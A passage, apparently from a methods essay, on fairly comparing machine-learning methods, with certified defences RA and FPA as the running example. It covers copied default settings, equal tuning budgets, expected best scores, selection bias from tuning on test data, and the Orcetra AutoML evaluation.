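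An obvious fix is to keep the proportion of visible features constant. For Weather, that gives 75 × 128/1,024 = 9.4, or about nine columns. The table shows the largest certificate a perfect model could get at each setting.

| Dataset and choice of e | d | e | Copies that show one altered feature | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, published | 1,024 | 75 | 7.3% | 9 |
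| Weather, copied | 128 | 75 | 58.6% | 0 |
| Weather, scaled | 128 | 9 | 7.0% | 9 |
| Weather, chosen by Hammoudeh and Lowd | 128 | 45 | 35.2% | 1 |
| Ames, copied | 352 | 75 | 21.3% | 2 |

Scaling makes certificates possible again, but the scaled value of nine columns is probably still a poor choice. RA's linear model predicted only 47.3% of the Weather cases correctly when it was given six columns at a time, and nine is not many more. Hammoudeh and Lowd got their best median with 45 columns, about five times the scaled value. A small random sample of pixels often gives a rough impression of the whole picture because neighbouring pixels are so similar. The columns of a table overlap less, so a model usually needs a larger share of them.

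The damage from copying e = 75 would be easy to miss in a table of medians. The improved version's median on Weather would fall from 1 to 0, and the original version's median was 0 even after tuning. Certified accuracy at attack size 1 would show the damage much more clearly, at zero instead of the 56.7% that the improved version reached at e = 20. On Ames, copying would limit RA to a certificate of 2, so RA could not have matched FPA's median of 3 with any model.

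Copying a published setting still leaves the author with a choice, because Levine and Feizi published a different value for each dataset. Their value for MNIST was 45, the same value Hammoudeh and Lowd ended up with on Weather. An author could therefore make RA fail completely or do about as well as possible in this table, and in both cases truthfully say the setting came from the original paper.

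The number of epochs has a similar problem. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so training for the published 400 epochs processes 20 million examples. The same number of epochs would process 1.2 billion examples on Weather and about one million on Ames.

### Defaults as a starting point for a search

Even a poor default might be a useful place to start tuning. Villagrán Prieto and Garrido-Merchán (2026) tested this in *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization*, using Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search that uses the scores so far to predict which settings to try next. They started some searches at or near the software defaults and others at random points, using three search programs, three types of model and five datasets.

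They made 48 comparisons for each way of starting from the defaults. Searches that began at the default itself reached their best score at least 10% sooner in 19 comparisons, random starts did so in 12, and the rest were ties. Random starts gave the better final score more often, 17 to 11. When the search began with several points near the default, the results were 18 to 15 on speed and 10 to 12 on the final score. None of these differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.141 to 0.908).

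These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The last one had only 22 comparisons that were not ties, and one side would have to win 16 of them to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage. Villagrán Prieto and Garrido-Merchán acknowledge this limit, and also that they cut every dataset to at most 1,000 rows. They studied one dataset, of images of letters, more closely. On that dataset, starting points closer to the defaults gave better scores early in the search but made no detectable difference by the end.

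This suggests that someone tuning a baseline can include the published values among the first settings with little extra work, and that doing so may help when there is time for only a few trials. But the published values should not determine the range of the search, because a search confined to values of e near 75 would have found little or nothing on Weather.

### When a default score is informative

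A default score is informative if the inventors supplied a rule for choosing settings on new data, rather than only the values they used on the datasets they tested. The rule might set e as a function of the number of columns, or give training length in steps instead of epochs. A later author can then apply it without making any choices, and a bad result counts against the method because its inventors claimed the rule would work.

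*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) shows how to derive and test such a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in an environment. The rule pools successful training runs from many environments and takes the median value of each setting. To test it, the researchers left out one environment at a time, computed the defaults from the others and checked whether each value fell within the range typical of the best quarter of runs in the omitted environment. The median values fell within that range more often than the alternatives did for every algorithm tested. A search in the target environment could still do better, because the most important settings and their best values differ between environments.

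The same approach does not give a clear answer for RA. Hammoudeh and Lowd got their best medians with e = 15 on CIFAR-10, 25 on MNIST and 60 on Ames. The median of these settings is 25, which would mean 25 visible columns on Weather. As proportions, the settings are 1.5%, 3.2% and 17.0%, and the median of 3.2% would mean only four columns. Three datasets, two of them of images, are too few to show which version is better, so RA has no established default for tables.

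Without such a rule, a default score is still worth reporting next to a tuned one. For RA on Weather, certified accuracy at attack size 1 would be 0% with the e copied from CIFAR-10 and 56.7% with e = 20. Readers who saw only the 0% would think that RA does not work on this table, when it works but needs tuning. If only the 56.7% were reported, they would not see what happens to a user who copies the published value.

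The new method needs both scores too. FPA got its best CIFAR-10 median with 115 models. If Hammoudeh and Lowd had used 115 models on Weather too, 102 of them would have had to predict the temperature from a single column, and the other 13 from two.

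## Giving every method the same tuning budget

Copied or default settings can fail for either method on new data, so authors usually search for better ones. The result then depends on how hard they search for each method. On one common view, a comparison is fair if authors give every method the same stated search effort, choose settings on validation data, and use the test set only once. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Coakley and Kirkpatrick, 2023) similarly describes a fair comparison as one that gives all models the same tuning and computing resources. It lists 41 design decisions that can lead to false conclusions, including selective tuning, where authors fine-tune the method they favour and neglect the baselines.

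The main argument for equal budgets is that a longer search tends to find a higher score even if the method is no better. Equal effort removes this advantage, and nobody has to judge whether the baseline's score is "good enough". Readers can check that the effort was equal only if the paper reports it, which few papers used to do. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues examined 50 random papers from a 2018 conference on language processing in *Show Your Work* (2019). Only 10% gave the number of settings tried, and 8% gave the ranges searched.

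### The procedure

In its simplest form, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the settings to tune for each method and give each setting a range.
2. Draw the same number of combinations at random for each method, and train a model with each combination. Each of these is one trial.
3. Score every model on validation data and keep the best combination.
4. Retrain with that combination several times, using different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).
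5. Measure the retrained models once on the test data, and report their average and spread.

For RA on Weather, the settings would be the learning rate, the number of epochs and e, the number of visible features. For FPA, they would include T, the number of models, and the number and depth of the trees.

Each search range also needs a sampling scale. If an author draws learning rates evenly between 0.0001 and 0.1, about 90% of them are above 0.01, and the small values get almost no trials. A logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same share of the draws.

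An adaptive search such as Bayesian optimisation often finds good settings sooner than random draws do, but Dodge and colleagues note that it is harder to reproduce, and that tuning by hand is the hardest to reproduce because different people make different decisions. Random trials are also independent of each other, so one can calculate what a shorter search would have found.

The validation step needs care on small datasets. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, compared a single validation set with five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models and validates each on a different fifth of the training data. Cross-validation gave better test results on nearly all of the 31 tabular datasets where they could compare the two. Some of the gain may have come from averaging the five models' predictions,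 which they did only with cross-validation.

Cross-validation would probably help on Ames. A fifth of its training rows is only 527 houses, so a certified accuracy of 50% on a single validation set has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Validating on each fifth in turn lowers this to about 1 point. Differences in certified accuracy between neighbouring values of e or T can easily be that small.

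Retraining matters because one run may be lucky. Gundersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of one network gave test accuracies from 9% to 99%. FPA also groups its features at random, which adds another source of luck, so its final score should be an average over several groupings.

### The expected best score at each budget

A fair result at one budget may not hold at another. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend plotting, for each number of trials n, the best validation score a search of n trials would find on average. An author who has already run N random trials can estimate the whole curve without training any more models.

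Suppose that the N scores, sorted upward, are v₁ to v_N. Pick n of them at random and keep the highest. The score vᵢ is the highest if the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 scores below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) ways for that to happen, out of C(N, n) ways to pick n scores. The expected best score is therefore

Σ vᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed over i from 1 to N.

For example, suppose five trials of method A score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and five trials of method B score 62, 64, 65, 66 and 67. With n = 2, there are ten possible pairs of trials for each method. For method A, 80 is the best score in four pairs, 70 in three, 60 in two and 50 in one, so the average best score is 70.

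| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 66.5 |
| 4 | 78.0 | 66.8 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 67.0 |

Method B is better for someone who can run only one trial, and method A is better for everyone else. In the table, method A scores 18 points higher with four trials than with one, so uneven budgets alone can produce a gap that large.

Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal with real models. They ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on the task of sorting sentences into five grades, from very negative to very positive. The network's best validation accuracy was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression. But logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials. Reporting only the two best accuracies would have misled anyone planning a short search.

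Median certified robustness can be minus infinity, which can make the expected best score minus infinity too. If we treat the CIFAR-10 medians of Levine and Feizi's poisoning defence (9, 5 and minus infinity) as three random trials, the expected best score is 7.7 for two trials but minus infinity for one. Certified accuracy at a fixed attack size avoids the problem. So does plotting the median outcome of a search instead of the mean, as long as fewer than half of the searches fail completely.

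### How far to trust the curve

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula above as a correction to the one in *Show Your Work*. The original formula allows the same trial to be picked more than once, so it underestimates the expected best score on average. For method A with five trials, the original formula gives 75.8 instead of 80. For method B, its estimate is only 0.4 points lower, because the scores are close together.

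The error therefore hurts methods that are hard to tune, and Tang and colleagues show that it can change which method ranks first. They simulated searches of 25 trials for two document classifiers: an LSTM (a network that reads text in order) and a simpler multilayer perceptron. The LSTM was truly better at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, but the original formula ranked the perceptron higher on average.

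Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the corrected formula is right on average but varies more from one search to the next. They took 100 real trials of each of two text classifiers, drew many smaller samples of 15 to 30 trials, and counted how often each formula picked the worse classifier. The corrected formula did so more often, and they still recommend the original.

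The test used the full budget, n = N, where the corrected formula returns the highest score seen, so the result is also a reason not to compare two methods by their single best scores. The choice of formula matters much less if the author runs many more trials than the budget of interest. With 100 trials, the two formulas gave very similar curves.

A bigger problem is that either formula can be wrong when there are few trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) took two samples of 25 trials from the data of Tang and colleagues. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the perceptron after 13 trials according to one formula and 20 according to the other, but in the second sample it never did.

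Lourie and colleagues derive confidence bands for the curve, which show when there is too little data to rank two methods. In their experiments with a language model, the bands required about 6.25 times as many trials as the largest budget to be covered at 80% confidence, so comparing two methods at a budget of 20 trials would take about 125 trials of each. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried only three learning rates for RA, which is far too few for any such curve.

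### When the search range decides the winner

Giving every method the same number of trials does not help if the good settings lie outside the search range. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* by training the same network on CIFAR-10 with three optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and heavy ball use one learning rate for all weights, while Adam adapts the step size for each weight.

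One study first repeated a well-known comparison of optimisers that tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. SGD and heavy ball had higher test accuracy than Adam. When the study also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's formula that most users leave alone, all three optimisers did about equally well.

ε matters because Adam divides each step by a measure of how large recent gradients have been, plus ε. If ε is huge, the divisor is almost the same for every weight, so Adam behaves much like heavy ball. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) states the general principle that an optimiser that can reproduce another's behaviour can never do worse than it, if tuned well enough. The search with the default ε had excluded the settings that make Adam behave like the other optimisers, so more trials could not have found them.

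Significance tests do not catch this either, because they compare only the settings that the search found. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that other researchers can replicate such a statistically significant result and still reach a completely wrong conclusion.

A range that looks neutral can also waste one method's budget. Suppose an author draws e for RA and T for FPA evenly from 1 to 128 on Weather, because the table has 128 features. RA cannot certify against even one altered feature if e is 64 or more, whereas FPA can with any T of 3 or more. With the same number of trials, RA therefore gets about half as many useful ones.

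A simple check is to see whether the best value lies near the end of its range, and to widen the range if it does. Cooper and colleagues did something similar when they later looked for a good range for ε. They moved the range upward until Adam's results got worse, and ended with values between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². Trials in such a preliminary search should also count towards the budget.

### A formal defence against convenient ranges

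Cooper and colleagues go further and ask when a conclusion is safe from every choice of range an author might have made. They imagine a demon that wants to deceive the reader. It can run any allowed search with any ranges and seeds, and delete the records of searches it dislikes. Its only limit is an expected computing time of t. It then shows the remaining records to the reader, who draws a conclusion from them.

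Let p be a claim such as "SGD beats Adam". They write Bp for "the reader concludes p" and ◇ₜ for "the demon can bring this about within time t". A way of drawing conclusions is safe if

not (◇ₜ Bp and ◇ₜ B not-p).

The test requires that if the demon can make the reader conclude p, it does not also have enough time to make the reader conclude not-p. The comparison of optimisers fails because one range leads to p and another to not-p. The demon represents the worst case, but an honest author who happens to choose an unlucky range can mislead readers in the same way.

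A sceptical reader can guard against the demon by accepting p only if an ordinary reader would conclude p from the records and the demon could not have led that ordinary reader to not-p within time t. To see why this works, suppose the demon could lead the sceptic to either conclusion. Leading the sceptic to p requires that no demon could lead the ordinary reader to not-p, but leading the sceptic to not-p requires the ordinary reader to conclude not-p. These requirements are incompatible, so the demon cannot lead the sceptic to both conclusions.

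This rule is hard to apply, since the sceptic would have to know everything that the demon could do. Cooper and colleagues therefore give a practical version for random search. The author runs K × R trials and splits them into R groups of K. The reader accepts a claim only if all R groups support it. They prove that this is safe if R is at least

√(t · exp(γK) / K),

where γ limits how much the allowed searches can differ. No set of values may be more than exp(γ) times as likely in one search as in another.

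The required number of groups grows only with the square root of the demon's time t, measured here in trials, but it grows exponentially with K. For a demon with 1,000 trials and groups of K = 10 trials, 17 groups (170 trials) are enough if no set of values can be more than about 10% likelier in one search than in another (γ = 0.1). If some sets can be twice as likely, the author needs 320 groups, or 3,200 trials, which is more than the demon has.

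The guarantee also does not cover the disagreement that motivated it, where one search fixes ε at its default and another draws it from a wide range. The two searches have almost no settings in common, so no finite γ covers both. The theorem protects against small differences between reasonable ranges, but someone still has to decide which ranges are reasonable.

In their experiment, Cooper and colleagues used a looser version with 200 trials per optimiser. They drew 11 results at a time, took the majority conclusion, and counted how often each conclusion won over 10,000 draws. "SGD does not beat Adam" won in 78.8% of the draws, and "heavy ball does not beat Adam" won in 83.2%. A reader who requires 75% agreement would accept both claims, but one who requires 80% would accept only the claim about heavy ball, and one who requires 90% would accept neither.

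An author comparing certified defences could use the idea without the theorem by repeating the search with a second plausible set of ranges. If the winner changes, the comparison does not settle which method is better.

### Equal trials or equal time

Even with sensible ranges, "the same budget" can mean different things. The number of trials is the easiest to count, but a method with more settings needs more trials to cover its range. Suppose a trial succeeds only if every setting falls within the best fifth of its range. The chance of at least one success in 50 random trials is then 87% with two settings, 33% with three and 8% with four.

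Whether an equal budget is unfair to a method with more settings depends on what the extra settings do. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark suite for optimisers, calls for equal computing budgets, especially when methods have different numbers of settings. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) argues that the comparison should include the computation spent on the search, since this shows how easy a method is to use. On that view, a method with many sensitive settings deserves its lower score at small budgets.

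However, a method should not be penalised for having a setting that nobody needs to tune. Lourie and colleagues compared tuning five settings of a language model with tuning four and leaving the number of epochs at its default. After adjusting for the amount of computation, they found weak evidence that keeping the default was better. Researchers comparing methods should therefore be free to fix some of the competitor's settings if good defaults exist.

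Giving methods equal computing time can give them very different numbers of trials. In the experiment with sentences, one trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the convolutional network on a graphics card. The network could finish two trials in the time logistic regression needed for all 50.

For certified defences, the gap can be much larger because certification itself takes time. The table shows the total certification time on Weather for a search that scores each trial on 1,000 validation cases.

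| | RA | FPA |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 0.31 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| One trial (1,000 cases) | 5.2 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 50 trials | 4.3 hours | 5 seconds |

Certifying 50 trials takes RA 4.3 hours, and FPA could certify 155,000 trials in that time. Training also takes time, so the ratio for complete trials would be different. But a budget of five minutes of certification per method would be too short for one full RA trial.

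Much of RA's computation can be avoided during the search, because only the final certificates need 100,000 partial copies of each input. With 1,000 copies, the standard error of a vote share is at most 1.6 percentage points, which should be small enough to tell good settings from bad ones. Certifying 50 trials would then take under three minutes. Applying an equal-time rule without this shortcut would penalise RA for a careless search procedure.

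Time limits can also stop a search before a slow model reaches its best performance, as Tschalzev and colleagues found in a popular benchmark for tabular data. They recommend that every comparison include at least one strong baseline, namely boosted trees tuned with 100 trials, five-fold cross-validation and no time limit.

Whether to give each method equal trials or equal time depends on the claim. If a paper claims that FPA gives larger certificates, equal numbers of trials are the more relevant test because they give the slower method a proper chance. If it claims that FPA is the better choice for someone with one afternoon and one computer, equal time is more relevant. Dodge and colleagues used time to compare three ways of representing words in a text classifier. The simplest was best for budgets under two hours, a more complex one for budgets between about six hours and a day, and the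 one that needed the most computation for budgets such as ten days.

### Labour and prior knowledge

Counting trials or computing time doesn't account for what an author already knows. Someone who has worked on a method for a year knows which settings fail and can leave them out of the search range. Suppose method A's author knows to avoid the settings that scored 40 and 50 in the earlier example. The remaining scores are 60, 70 and 80, so a single trial now gives 70 on average and beats method B's 64.8, with no change to the method, the number of trials or the computing time.

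Published results often depend on unreported tuning. Dodge and colleagues estimated how much by running random searches until the expected best score matched the published one. For BiDAF, a network that answers questions about a text, this took 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics card, although its developers had reported no such search.

Dodge and colleagues did the same for a paper that introduced a new model and compared it with three others. Matching the published score took about 20 trials for the new model but only two for the simplest baseline. The new model's developers may have put much more effort into it than into the others, although a simple model also needs less tuning. The estimates also depend on the ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose.

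One remedy is to take the tuning ranges from someone with no stake in the result. Tschalzev and colleagues suggest using the ranges built into automatic tuning programs such as AutoGluon. This would work for the boosted trees inside FPA, but RA has no established ranges for tabular data. Lourie and colleagues mention methods that learn suitable ranges from data, though they chose the ranges for their own experiments by intuition and experience, as most researchers do.

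Dodge and colleagues doubt that there is any simple way to make a comparison fair, but they point out that a method that wins with the smaller budget would still win if given more. When the winner had the larger budget, either the method or the budget could be responsible. An author who cannot measure the advantage of knowing the new method well can therefore compensate by giving the competitor more trials. If the new method still wins, uneven tuning is a much less likely explanation.

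## Tuning the competitor hard and reporting its best result

Some authors go further than giving the competitor extra trials and search its settings as thoroughly as they can. They then report the best score that any setting reached, even if this means choosing by the test data. Hammoudeh and Lowd may have done this for RA on Weather and Ames, where they reported the best-performing settings without saying which data they used to choose them. Choosing on test data breaks a basic rule of machine learning, but here it helps the competitor, which makes it harder for the authors' own method to win.

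### Why a handicap makes a win safer

A competitor's reported score can differ from the best it could do for two reasons. The search may miss the best settings, which lowers the score. Picking the highest of several noisy test scores adds some luck, which raises it:

reported score = best possible score − shortfall of the search + luck.

Suppose RA could certify 60% of the Ames houses against some attack with ideal settings. The search finds settings whose true rate is 58%, a shortfall of two points, but luck adds four, so the paper reports 62%. If the author fixed FPA's settings in advance and FPA scores 65%, it beats both the reported 62% and the 60% that RA could have reached. Any score that beats RA's reported result also beats its ideal one whenever the luck is at least as large as the shortfall. Nobody knows either number exactly, so the author searches hard to make the shortfall small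 and does not subtract the luck from RA's score.

The argument is tighter for the settings the author tried. The highest test score among them is at least as high as the test score of the truly best setting, so on average it is at least as high as that setting's true score. A setting chosen on validation data can at most equal the best one, so on average its test score is no higher than the best setting's true score. The two scores therefore give rough upper and lower limits on what the competitor can do within the range searched.

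The argument works only if every doubtful choice favours the competitor, because a single choice that hurts it by an unknown amount can outweigh the luck in its best result. Using linear models for RA and boosted trees for FPA was such a choice, so the extra run of FPA with linear models mattered.

Even when every choice does favour the competitor, the argument only supports concluding that the new method is better if it wins. A new method that loses narrowly to an over-tuned baseline may still be better. If FPA had scored 61% in the example, it would have appeared to lose to RA's 62%, although it was better than anything RA could do.

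The argument also fails if the author picked the new method's settings on the test data. Both scores then benefit from luck, and the new method's score may benefit more if the author tried more settings for it. On Ames, Hammoudeh and Lowd list 11 values of the robustness setting for each method, so if they had chosen both on the test houses, RA would have gained no advantage from this choice.

A lucky trial also won't help if the search covers the wrong settings. With 75 visible columns on Weather, an author could try a hundred learning rates for RA and still certify no prediction against even one altered feature.

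### How much luck the best score contains

The size of the luck depends on the number of test cases and the number of settings. Suppose that k settings all have the same true accuracy p, and that the author scores each on n test cases. Each score then varies around p with a standard error of

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the k scores exceeds p by σ · m(k) on average, where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. This average excess is the selection bias. The maximum is below x only if all k draws are, which has probability Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw is below x. The mean of this distribution is m(k), which gives m(2) = 0.56 and m(10) = 1.54.

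At 60% accuracy, σ is 2.9 percentage points for the 293 test houses in Ames and 0.07 points for the 531,720 test cases in Weather.

| Settings tried | m(k) | Bias on Ames (points) | Bias on Weather (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.4 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.2 | 0.17 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few settings. On Ames, the first ten add 4.4 points, or about 13 houses, and going from 10 settings to 100 adds less than three more. On Weather, the bias is tiny, but even a tiny bias can change the median by a whole feature. FPA's median of 4 there depends on certifying 50.01% of the cases, so a bias of 0.1 points would be enough to raise the median from 3 to 4.

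In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) credit a 2010 paper by Cawley and Talbot on over-fitting in model selection with the general argument, including the point that the bias grows with the number of configurations compared.

The figures in the table are upper estimates, mainly because an author scores all the settings on the same test cases. If the 293 houses happen to be easy to price, every setting's score rises together, and this shared error doesn't help any setting to come first. Only the cases on which settings differ can do that. Suppose that any two settings disagree on a share q of the cases, meaning that one gets the case right and the other wrong. The bias is then about

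m(k) · √(q/(2n)).

If errors are independent and accuracy is 60%, q is 48%, which gives the 4.4 points in the table. If two settings disagree on only 12% of the houses, the bias from ten settings falls to 2.2 points. An author who has saved the individual predictions can count the disagreements and compute this estimate without training anything.

The bias is even smaller when the settings differ in how well they perform. If one setting is clearly better than the rest, it will score best on almost any test set, so choosing on the test data rarely changes which setting is picked.

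### What test-set tuning does to image and text models

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the bias directly. In each run, they drew a fresh split of the data, trained models with 30 random combinations of settings, and scored every model on both the validation and the test data. They compared the best test score with the test score of the model that did best on the validation data. They did 30 runs for each of eight architectures on five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in all. The paper extends Fregonara's (2026) master's thesis of the same title, which covered only the two image benchmarks.

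The table shows three of the benchmarks. MNIST-1D represents handwritten digits as one-dimensional signals, and the task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Benchmark | Average gain from test-set tuning, by architecture (points) | Runs with no gain | Neighbours that swap if only the lower one tunes on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48.3% | 1 of 7 |
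| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41.2% | 3 of 7 |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 12.9% | 5 of 7 |

The gains from picking settings on test data instead of validation data are small, roughly half the variation between runs on the image benchmarks. In nearly all the runs with no gain, the same combination of settings scored best on both. The gains also look like pure luck. When Fregonara and colleagues tried the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on 2,000 newly collected images, those picked on test data did no better than those picked on validation data, apart from ordinary noise.

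When every architecture was tuned on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, and on MRPC only two adjacent architectures swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that such tuning does little harm to a comparison if everyone does it, and they encourage authors to report it openly. They add that comparing a test-tuned model with a validation-tuned one favours the test-tuned model.

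Favouring the competitor creates this uneven comparison. The last column of the table shows how much it can matter, based on the published averages. For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, only the lower-ranked method gets the benefit of test-set tuning. The order then reverses in 9 of the 21 pairs. In those pairs, an author whose new method was actually the better one would report that it lost. Neighbours often have similar averages, so this result tells us little about methods with a large lead, but many published improvements are about this small.

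MRPC had 4,076 examples in total, while Ames has 2,930 houses. A gain of one or two points on Ames therefore seems more likely than the full 4.4. The comparison is loose because Fregonara and colleagues tested only classification and measured ordinary accuracy instead of certificates. They also cite earlier work suggesting that the problem may be worse for regression.

### When the new method gets the luck and the extra time

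Zhang and Zhao found both test-set selection and uneven computing time in an evaluation of their own software. Their tool, Orcetra, is an AutoML program, which chooses a type of model and its settings automatically. They compared it with two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 tabular datasets, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%. The rest were ties.

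Orcetra scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the best one, while its competitors chose their models using training data. It also checked the time only before starting a new candidate, so a slow model could run long past the limit. Its median run took 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon, and its longest took more than 22 minutes.

Zhang and Zhao then reran 143 of the datasets. They moved selection to validation data, stopped the search from outside and gave each program an equal share of the processor. Orcetra's share of wins on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, compared with 28.0% for FLAML and 27.3% for AutoGluon. In direct comparisons, Orcetra no longer had a statistically significant lead over either rival.

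To isolate the effect of selection, they scored the same searches in different ways on 104 datasets. Orcetra won on 37.5% of them when selection used test scores and 32.7% when it used validation scores, so using the test data raised its win rate by 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the remaining fall to computing time.

That attribution is less certain than the 4.8 points. The candidates in the corrected run also trained on less data, and an earlier comparison doesn't fit it well. Orcetra and FLAML ran one dataset at a time with a 30-second limit and used almost the same median time (30.0 and 31.3 seconds), yet Orcetra won 78.4% of the datasets and FLAML 14.6%. If selection adds only about five points, the cause of such a large lead is unclear. The preprint still marks several figures as pending, so its numbers may change.

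The bias in accuracy averaged only 0.27 points and was zero on two thirds of the classification datasets they examined, though it reached 3.25 points on one. Even the average was larger than Orcetra's median lead of 0.10 points over its better rival in the original comparison. A win rate counts a lead of any size as a full win, so a small bias can decide many close contests. More datasets would not have revealed the problem, because a consistent bias can also produce a highly significant result. The original lead over FLAML had a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵.

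Zhang and Zhao had predicted a bias of up to 1.30 points, nearly five times the measured bias. Part of the gap comes from their formula, σ√(2 ln K), which overstates the expected maximum of K draws. The exact value would give a prediction of about 1.0 point for the 40 candidates they assumed, and about 0.8 for the 16 that the corrected search typically reached. Shared test cases and clearly inferior candidates probably explain most of the rest.

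A busy computer can also make a time limit unfair. When Zhang and Zhao reran 131 regression datasets with a newer version of Orcetra, its wins rose from 70 to 91, although its score was identical on 117 of them. The machine was under a heavier load the second time, so the rivals, which kept more closely to the time limit, fitted fewer models, while Orcetra ran longer. An author who reruns only one method later, or runs the methods under different loads, can therefore change the winner by accident.

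Orcetra's win was very weak evidence in its favour because Orcetra received both the extra time and the lucky scores. The win would have been strong evidence if its rivals had received them instead.

### Certified training on the evaluation images

Tuning on test data also occurs in research on certified defences. In certified training, developers train a neural network so that a separate program called a verifier can prove that small changes to all the pixels will not alter a prediction. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) proposes three such methods. Each has a robustness setting, α, that trades ordinary accuracy for predictions that are easier to certify.

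For the main comparison, the researchers chose settings directly on the evaluation images. They call this "seemingly standard practice" in the area and say they followed it for a fair comparison with published scores. In a separate study, they chose α on the last fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, retrained on all the training images and scored the result on the test images. The table compares two of their methods, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, under both procedures. Attack sizes are the largest allowed change to a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and ordinary accuracy is in brackets.

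| Attack size | Method | α chosen on evaluation images | Certified accuracy | α chosen on validation images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 63.78% (80.09%) | 0.01 | 63.70% (79.95%) |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.004 | 63.24% (80.11%) | 0.007 | 63.33% (79.26%) |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 35.27% (53.71%) | 0.5 | 35.11% (53.62%) |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.5 | 35.44% (53.35%) | 0.3 | 33.84% (57.15%) |

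For CC-IBP, both procedures chose the same α, so the differences of 0.08 and 0.16 points must have other causes. The verifier had up to 30 minutes per image in the main comparison but only 10 in the validation study. Retraining also adds noise, and certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.29 points when the researchers repeated the CC-IBP experiment at the larger attack size.

The only large difference, for MTL-IBP at 8/255, mostly reflects a different balance between ordinary and certified accuracy. Validation used a combined measure of ordinary and certified performance and led to a network with 1.6 points less certified accuracy but 3.8 points more ordinary accuracy. None of the four rows shows a clear selection bias, which is plausible with 10,000 test images. However, the test is incomplete because all settings except α kept the values used in the main comparison.

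Tuning the competitor made a much larger difference. SABR, an earlier method, had a published certified accuracy of 20.46% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, or 21.36% with a wider network. The best of the three new methods reached 26.39%. When the researchers tuned SABR themselves, its certified accuracy rose to 25.85%, which cut the new method's lead from five points to about half a point. SABR's ordinary accuracy also rose, from under 29% to 38.68%.

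They chose SABR's new settings on the 10,000 evaluation images, so some of its gain may be luck. At this accuracy, the standard error is 0.44 points, and even choosing the best of ten settings with independent errors would inflate the result by only about 0.7 points, so most of the gain of more than four points must be real. The published value of α was 0.4 and the new one was 0.01, so a search confined to values near the published one would have missed it.

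This is the strongest case for tuning the competitor hard. A validation set would have prevented at most a small bias here, while using SABR's published score would have made the comparison wrong by several times as much.

### What happens to an inflated score later

An over-tuned baseline hurts only the author's own method in the paper that first reports it. Other papers may then copy the number into their tables as the competitor's score, usually without explaining how the author chose the settings. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* takes the competitors' scores in its main comparison from earlier papers, and notes elsewhere that these scores typically came from tuning directly on the test set.

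Suppose RA's true score on Ames is 60%, but a paper reports 64.4% after picking the best of ten settings on the test houses. Someone later invents a defence whose true score is 62% and chooses its settings on validation data. It will appear to trail RA by 2.4 points. The inventor may abandon the better method, or may tune it on the test houses too so that it can compete. *Expressive Losses* tuned on test data and gave fairness to published results as the reason.

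### Separate validation data and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to choose settings on validation data, as in the procedure for equal budgets. Weather is large enough to do this with almost no loss. Setting aside a tenth of the three million training rows gives about 301,000 validation cases, on which a score of 60% has a standard error of 0.09 points.

On Ames, setting aside a fifth of the 2,637 training houses leaves 2,110 for training during the search. The author can then retrain the chosen model on all the training houses. In Zhang and Zhao's experiment on 104 datasets, retraining on the full training data raised Orcetra's win rate from 32.7% to 40.4%, a larger effect than looking at the test data had.

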